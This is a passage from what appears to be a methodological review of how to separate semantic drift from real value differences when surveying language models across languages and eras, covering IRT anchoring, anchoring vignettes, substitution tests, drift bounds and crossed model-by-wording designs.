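None of these studies estimated how each item works in each language for models with the same latent trait. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, did this for tests of ability. They gave 102 models the MGSM benchmark's 250 arithmetic word problems in eleven languages, and gave 103 models 400 exam questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. They estimated each item's difficulty in each language using a simplified two-parameter logistic model in which all items are equally sensitive to ability.

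A model that is weak in Swahili will do worse on almost every Swahili item, even if no particular item has changed. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these items to put each language on the English scale, then tested the remaining items for differential item functioning (DIF).

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU items showed differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. Across languages, the rate ranged from 34% to 63% for MGSM and from 21% to 69% for Global MMLU, where Swahili had the highest rate. Across both benchmarks, the average change in an item's difficulty was enough to change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

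These results show that item-level tests are feasible with language models as respondents, but they don't isolate word meaning. An arithmetic problem can become harder in Swahili because it was mistranslated, contains a rare word, or covers a subject the models have learned less about in Swahili. The researchers also chose the anchors using the same answers they were testing, so the method would miss any shift that all the anchors shared. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might show less DIF.

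Value items would probably be harder to compare than these ability items. The order of difficulty was more similar across languages for science and medicine (an agreement score of 0.65, where 1 means an identical order) than for the humanities, business and social science (0.56). Questions about family or authority have more in common with the second group.

Dhar and colleagues also fitted a model in which items can differ in discrimination, which corresponds to the loading in a factor model. On MGSM, agreement between languages was only 0.19 for discrimination, compared with 0.53 for difficulty in the same model. When they split the tested AI models into two halves, the estimates within each language agreed well, so noise is unlikely to fully explain the low agreement between languages. If value items behaved the same way, researchers could not safely compare average scores across languages,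 or even associations between values and other variables.

A similar analysis of value items would score agreement in place of correctness. The five models in the Political Compass study would be far too few, but a hundred might be enough if they were sufficiently independent. The analysis would also need balanced items for and against each value to control for response bias.

### Moral judgments in six languages

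Moral dilemmas add another complication, because researchers often score a model by how well it agrees with people. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 open-weight models dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had to decide, for instance, whether an action was permissible or an excuse was reasonable, and explain why. The main score, weighted F1, measures how well their decisions matched human judgments, with 1 for a perfect match. A lower score in Hindi therefore means less agreement with those judgments, and doesn't by itself show that a model gave less weight to fairness or authority in Hindi.

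Models did best in English when the dilemmas and human judgments came from English sources. On dilemmas from a Chinese source, they did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Farid and colleagues also used the UniMoral dataset, whose dilemmas and judgments they describe as native to each language. On that dataset, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

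Farid and colleagues conclude that translation alone can't explain the differences. The UniMoral result supports this conclusion, because the models had no translated dilemmas to misread. But if each language has its own dilemmas and judges, some languages may have harder cases or judges who disagree more. The models may also understand Hindi less well than English. None of these explanations requires a word to have changed its meaning or a model to have changed its values.

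The check on the translated dilemmas was too coarse to detect drift in single words. Farid and colleagues drew random samples of ten scenarios, represented each translation as a vector and plotted the results. Translations of the same scenario lay close together, which rules out a translation that describes a different event. But replacing the word for "reasonable" with one closer to "fair" would probably barely change the vector for a whole story.

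They also translated a dictionary of moral words and used it to see which kinds of language went with a favourable judgment. Words about loyalty went with approval in Hindi but with disapproval in English, Russian and Chinese. The models may weigh loyalty differently in Hindi, or the difference may come from the dictionary, which the researchers translated word by word, with native speakers checking only the doubtful entries. When they translated the entries back into English, the similarity to the originals was 0.68 for Arabic and 0.81 for Hindi. A separate analysis of UniMoral used people's answers to a moral questionnaire instead of the dictionary, and it found that loyalty didn't predict the models' decisions in Hindi.

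The models' explanations sometimes reveal errors that the scores don't. In one scenario, a person has stopped exercising with a trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself. In Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, the model accepted this as reasonable. In Arabic it rejected it, saying the trainer could no longer train people effectively and continuing with her would be pointless. But that is a reason to stop, so the model probably wasn't judging what it had been asked to judge. A researcher who saw only the yes-or-no decisions would have recorded a moral disagreement between the Arabic and English answers.

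## Study designs that separate drift from value change

In Farid and colleagues' study, a model misjudged the trainer scenario in Arabic, and readers can see this only because the model explained its answer. Most questionnaires record just a number, so researchers who want to catch such errors have to plan for them before collecting answers. Five designs can help, and a separate calculation can put a limit on how much of a difference drift explains. Survey researchers have used the first design, anchoring vignettes, on people since the early 2000s. Some published studies of language models resemble parts of these designs, but apparently none uses one in full to separate drift from value change.

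### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question about five imaginary people without clean drinking water, ranging from Alison, whose neighbours were about to vote out the incumbent, to Moses, who couldn't vote and "suffers in silence".

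In their raw answers, Chinese respondents claimed more say in government than Mexican respondents, who had recently voted out their ruling party. The order reversed when King and colleagues recoded each answer relative to the respondent's own ratings of the people described in the vignettes. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, a vignette character who cannot vote.

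The recoding needs no statistics. In an invented example, two respondents rate how much importance three people attach to chastity, from 1 (none) to 5 (very great), and then rate themselves. Ruth thinks married people may take lovers, Thomas thinks a couple may sleep together once they are engaged, and Edith thinks they must wait for the wedding. A respondent's recoded answer is 1 if they rate themselves below Ruth, 2 if level with her, 3 if between Ruth and Thomas, and so on up to 7 if above Edith.

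| Respondent | Ruth | Thomas | Edith | Self | Recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier era | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Later era | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The earlier respondent gives itself the same rating as Edith, while the later one matches only Thomas, who is less strict, so the earlier respondent cares more about chastity. The earlier respondent's raw answer is lower because it reserves high numbers for stricter people.

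This works under two assumptions. Response consistency means respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means all respondents see the same level of the trait in each vignette, and drift can violate this assumption. Suppose the vignette had said that Thomas thinks a man should "make love" only to the woman he is engaged to. In 1880, making love to somebody usually meant courting them. Two respondents from different periods have identical views, and both give Ruth 1, Edith 4 and themselves 3. The later respondent thinks the vignette is about sex, gives Thomas 2, and gets a recoded answer of 5. The earlier one reads it as a rule against flirting, gives Thomas 4, and gets a recoded answer of 3. The correction has created a difference between two equal raw answers. Researchers might not see the tie between Thomas and Edith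 as a warning, since *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* treats ties and misordered vignettes as a normal part of such data.

King and colleagues also assume that the question means the same thing to everyone, and they correct only for differences in how people use the answer options. A change in the meaning of "chastity" may still do limited harm, because a respondent who applies the new sense to both Edith and themselves keeps the same position relative to her. The method fails for "discriminating" because readers in one era would rank the vignettes by good taste and readers in another by prejudice, which leaves no common scale for recoding their answers.

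*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, shows what happens when the assumptions hold only partly. If $A$ is the true difference between two respondents, $D_s$ the distortion in their self-ratings and $D_v$ the distortion in their vignette ratings, the corrected difference is

$$(A + D_s) - D_v = A + (D_s - D_v)$$

If a self-rating is distorted by 0.5 and the vignette ratings by 0.4 in the same direction, the correction reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1. If the vignette ratings are instead distorted by 0.2 in the opposite direction, the error grows to 0.7. The guide argues that the correction usually helps, because the same person with the same habits gives both ratings. It cites a study of eyesight in which Slovaks did better than Chinese respondents on an eye chart but rated their own sight lower. Correcting the self-ratings with vignettes restored the order found with the chart.

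Later tests were less favourable. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, rejected both assumptions for older English people's reports of their physical and mental functioning, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, studied people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries. They found that vignette equivalence held within some countries but not between them, and concluded that the method could not correct comparisons between countries. Their vignettes covered things like difficulty in walking, which is easier to describe plainly than a moral outlook. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, replaced the text with pictures, but a model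 trained only on old text can't process images.

For language models, vignettes remain a proposal. A researcher could present each one in a fresh conversation so that no rating influences the next. The main worry would be response consistency. If a developer has trained a model to be guarded about its own opinions, the model may rate Thomas freely and itself cautiously, and the vignettes won't reveal the caution. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) seems to have the closest existing method, which turns a free-text reply into a number by comparing its embedding with a statement written for each point on the scale. Statements in natural, behavioural language worked much better than formal survey wording. But the researcher fixes these statements in advance and the model never rates them, so they can't show how the model uses the scale.

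### Replacing the suspect word

A substitution test applies Chalmers's idea of barring a disputed word. The researcher gives both sides the original item and then versions that spell out each sense of the suspect word. The word explains the gap between their answers if the gap disappears in the new versions, but not if it stays just as large when both sides answer about the same sense.

The test assumes that both sides understand the definition alike and that substituting it for the word changes only the sense. But definitions often change the tone too. "Having sex only within marriage" is much less warm than "chastity", and ratings may fall for that reason. As a control, the researcher also substitutes definitions for some words whose meanings have been stable and checks how much the gap between the two sides changes. A change of 0.4 points for "chastity" is weak evidence of drift if the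 controls change by 0.3.

Such controls are essential when studying language models, because small changes in wording can alter their answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to models in 6 to 20 paraphrases each. Answers sometimes depended on whether "God" had a capital letter or "organisation" had an *s* or a *z*. The models also tended to choose some answer labels over others with nearly the same meaning, such as "somewhat important" over "moderately important".

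Levy Yeyati and colleagues came closest to a substitution test on models when they reworded the Political Compass questionnaire by translating it into German and back. Answers to individual items stayed similar, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between the two versions in each language. But the rewording removed one difference between languages and created others. Qwen-2.5 had the same economic score in English and Spanish with the official versions, but was 1.5 points further left in Spanish with the reworded ones. Four of the five models moved clearly left in Spanish after the rewording, compared with one before. Since nearly every item changed at once, the study can't show which words were responsible, but it does show that one paraphrase is too few. With several paraphrases of each sense, a researcher can compare the effect of changing the sense with the ordinary effect of changing the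 wording.

### Concrete choices

A researcher can also leave out moral vocabulary and ask what someone should do in a particular situation. The questions Yakura and colleagues prepared for talkie partly follow this approach, since they name an act and ask the model to judge it. Their screening rules are useful for writing such questions. The team rejected a poll question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, because a change in the answers would reflect what people had learned about disease. They also rejected one about whether government lotteries would encourage gambling, because it asks for a prediction.

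Beliefs about facts can affect concrete choices too. Suppose respondents are asked whether a poor family should send its twelve-year-old to work in a mill. A respondent in 1880 may say yes and one today may say no, although both value schooling equally, because the first assumes that the family will otherwise go hungry. The researcher can state the family's income and the cost of school, but every added sentence introduces more words whose meanings may have drifted. The design therefore depends on a short description giving both groups the same understanding of the relevant facts. This is more plausible for a question about returning a lost purse than for one involving law, medicine or money.

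Some values also depend on the word that names them. A clerk may return a banknote because he is honest, fears dismissal, or wants to deserve to be called a man of honour. Asking only whether he would return it doesn't reveal which motive he has. If people in 1880 and today make the same choice, the researcher learns that they agree on what to do with the banknote but misses the decline of honour as an ideal. Asking for their reasons recovers some of this information, but it also reintroduces words whose meanings may have changed.

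A direct test for drift in language models would put the same issues to the same models as both abstract statements and concrete choices. GYROval, the benchmark of choices between two reasonable actions, is the closest existing work. Its scores changed little between English and Russian, but Didenko and colleagues did not also present the issues as abstract statements. If two languages or eras differ on the statements but not on the matching choices, drift is one explanation. Another is that models answer the two formats differently whatever the words mean, so the comparison should include some values whose vocabulary has been stable.

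### Screening items by drift

The designs described so far change the questions, but a researcher who has to use an existing questionnaire can look for items whose words have kept their meaning and use them as anchors. King and colleagues object that when experts simply designate anchors, it's unclear how they know those items are sound. Historical texts provide some evidence of which words have kept their meaning, and this evidence is independent of the respondents' answers.

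For each item, the researcher would list the words that carry its meaning and compare their change scores with those of stable words of similar frequency. Annotators would then read sample uses of any word with a doubtful score. The researcher would use the items that pass as anchors and let the parameters of the other items vary, as in partial invariance. If the anchors give similar estimates of how much the trait has changed, the overall estimate is more credible.

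Screening items by their wording assumes that if an item's words are stable in texts, the item works the same way in both periods or communities. This can fail because embeddings often miss a change in tone, or because the answer labels have drifted, which affects every item. Screening can also be too strict, because a change of topic can raise a word's drift score even if its meaning is the same. A screened purity scale might keep only its blandest items and no longer measure quite the same thing.

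Nobody seems to have used drift scores to choose anchors for a questionnaire given to language models. Studies of models choose anchors from the answers instead, as Dhar and colleagues did with arithmetic problems. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also checked its anchors with two other methods of detecting differential item functioning. Their item rankings correlated only weakly with the original method's, at 0.36 and 0.24. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure, one of the two, gave no result for about a third of the comparisons, and on one of its measures the anchors looked worse than the other items. The paper attributes this to very large overall differences between languages. All three methods rely on the same answers, so they could all miss a shift shared by every anchor. Evidence from texts could reveal some of those shifts.

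### Bounding the effect of drift

Even without a trustworthy correction, a researcher can calculate how much of a difference drift could explain. Suppose the mean of a six-item scale differs by 0.30 between two eras. Two items contain suspect words, and drift could have shifted the answers to each by at most 0.5. The most that drift can contribute to the scale mean is then

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5}{6} \approx 0.17$$

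At least 0.13 of the difference remains. Drift could also have worked in the other direction and hidden part of the change, so the difference without drift lies between 0.13 and 0.47. (All these numbers are invented.)

The limit of 0.5 has to come from evidence about answers, such as a substitution test, because a cosine distance can't be converted into points on a scale. Suppose respondents' answers differ by 0.8 points depending on which sense the item spells out, and annotated samples show that the share of uses in the newer sense has risen by 60 percentage points. If respondents read the word in each sense about as often as writers use it, the change in meaning has shifted the average answer by about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 points. The researcher should repeat the test on both sides of the comparison, take the larger result and allow for sampling error, which could easily push the limit above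 0.5.

The bound also assumes that the other four items haven't drifted. If each of them could have shifted by 0.1, drift could explain another 0.07, leaving only about 0.07 unexplained. If all six could have shifted by 0.5, drift could explain the whole difference. Without good evidence for a limit, it is better to report how far each suspect item would have to shift to account for the entire 0.30. Here that break-even point is 0.9, and readers can judge whether it is plausible. Any difference that drift doesn't explain may still come from response bias or from differences in who wrote the training texts.

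### Crossing model with wording

A researcher with models from two eras can give both models each item in both period and modern wording. The obvious pair is talkie and its modern twin, which the developers share on their Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, for controlled comparisons. The page lists an instruction-tuned version of talkie but only an untuned version of the twin, so the fairest comparison uses the untuned version of each.

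This table gives invented answers on a 1-to-4 scale. The period wording is "a discriminating person is to be admired", and the modern wording is "a person with good judgment is to be admired". Each row assumes that only one thing differs.

| What differs | Historical model, period wording | Historical model, modern wording | Modern model, period wording | Modern model, modern wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
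| The word's meaning | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The value | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The strength of the wording | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The main effect of the model is the gap between the two models, averaged over the wordings. In the second row, this gap is 2 points and reflects the difference in values. The main effect of wording is the gap between the wordings, averaged over the models. In the third row, this gap is 1 point because both models agree more readily with the modern wording.

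The interaction is the gap between the models under period wording minus the gap under modern wording. It is 3 − 0 = 3 in the first row and zero in the others. A large interaction is the sign of drift, so the researcher should check it before the main effects. The models in the first row have the same values, but the main effect of model is still 1.5 points because it averages the gap of 3, which comes from misreading, with the gap of 0.

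An interaction can arise without drift if each model performs better on prose from its own time. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday scenes in older prose, their historical model became more accurate and a modern model became less accurate. Researchers therefore need control items without suspect words, rewritten in the same way, and should look for a larger interaction on the suspect items than on the controls. Even the talkie pair differs in ability. Levine and colleagues found that removing anachronistic questions only roughly halved talkie's disadvantage on knowledge tests.

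The two versions are hard to write, partly because old words can form a modern phrase. Underwood and colleagues compare "the real cause", a common phrase in the 19th century, with "the primary driver", which was rare before 1960. A researcher should take period wording from period texts where possible and check the date of whole phrases. If a drifted word remains in both versions, or the answer labels have drifted, that drift will not show up in the interaction.

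Untuned models also need careful prompting. Yakura and colleagues found that when a sentence continued with "because", talkie repeated its verdict as the reason, while "The reason is that" avoided this. For the crossed design, the researcher could skip free text and compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers.

No published study seems to have measured values by testing both historical and modern models on both period and modern wording. If a study used only one pair of models, its results would apply only to that pair, however many items it included. Yakura and colleagues suggest a series of models with training cutoffs from 1900 to 2000, which would allow a sharper test. If texts show that the prejudiced sense of "discriminating" became dominant in particular decades, a gap in answers to the period wording should appear between models whose training ends before those decades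 and models whose training ends after them, while the gap for the modern wording should stay the same.

### Matching designs to comparisons

The crossed design is the best starting point for comparing models of different eras, because both models can answer any wording the researcher writes. Screening also works better here than elsewhere, because a researcher with access to the training texts can measure how each model's sources used a word instead of relying on a general historical corpus.

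When a study tests one model in several languages or dialects, substitution is more practical, with two or more independent translations of each sense. Vignettes can help show whether the model uses the answer labels differently in each language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each language and naming the version of the questionnaire, which makes the test easier for others to repeat.

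Successive versions of one model are the easiest to compare, if the developer still offers the older one. Most words will have changed little in meaning, so there should be plenty of anchors, and a substitution test on a few suspect words such as "equity" takes very little work. If another model scores the answers, the researcher should use the same version of it for both sets.

Vignettes suit comparisons between a model and living people, who can rate the same cases. King and colleagues also developed a statistical version of the method in which only a random subsample has to rate the vignettes. This version requires information, such as age or education, that predicts how people use the scale, and it's unclear what information would do this for a model. When the human answers come from an old poll, researchers can't ask the respondents new questions. They can only screen the items against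 texts of the time and calculate a bound, using a limit taken from other respondents.
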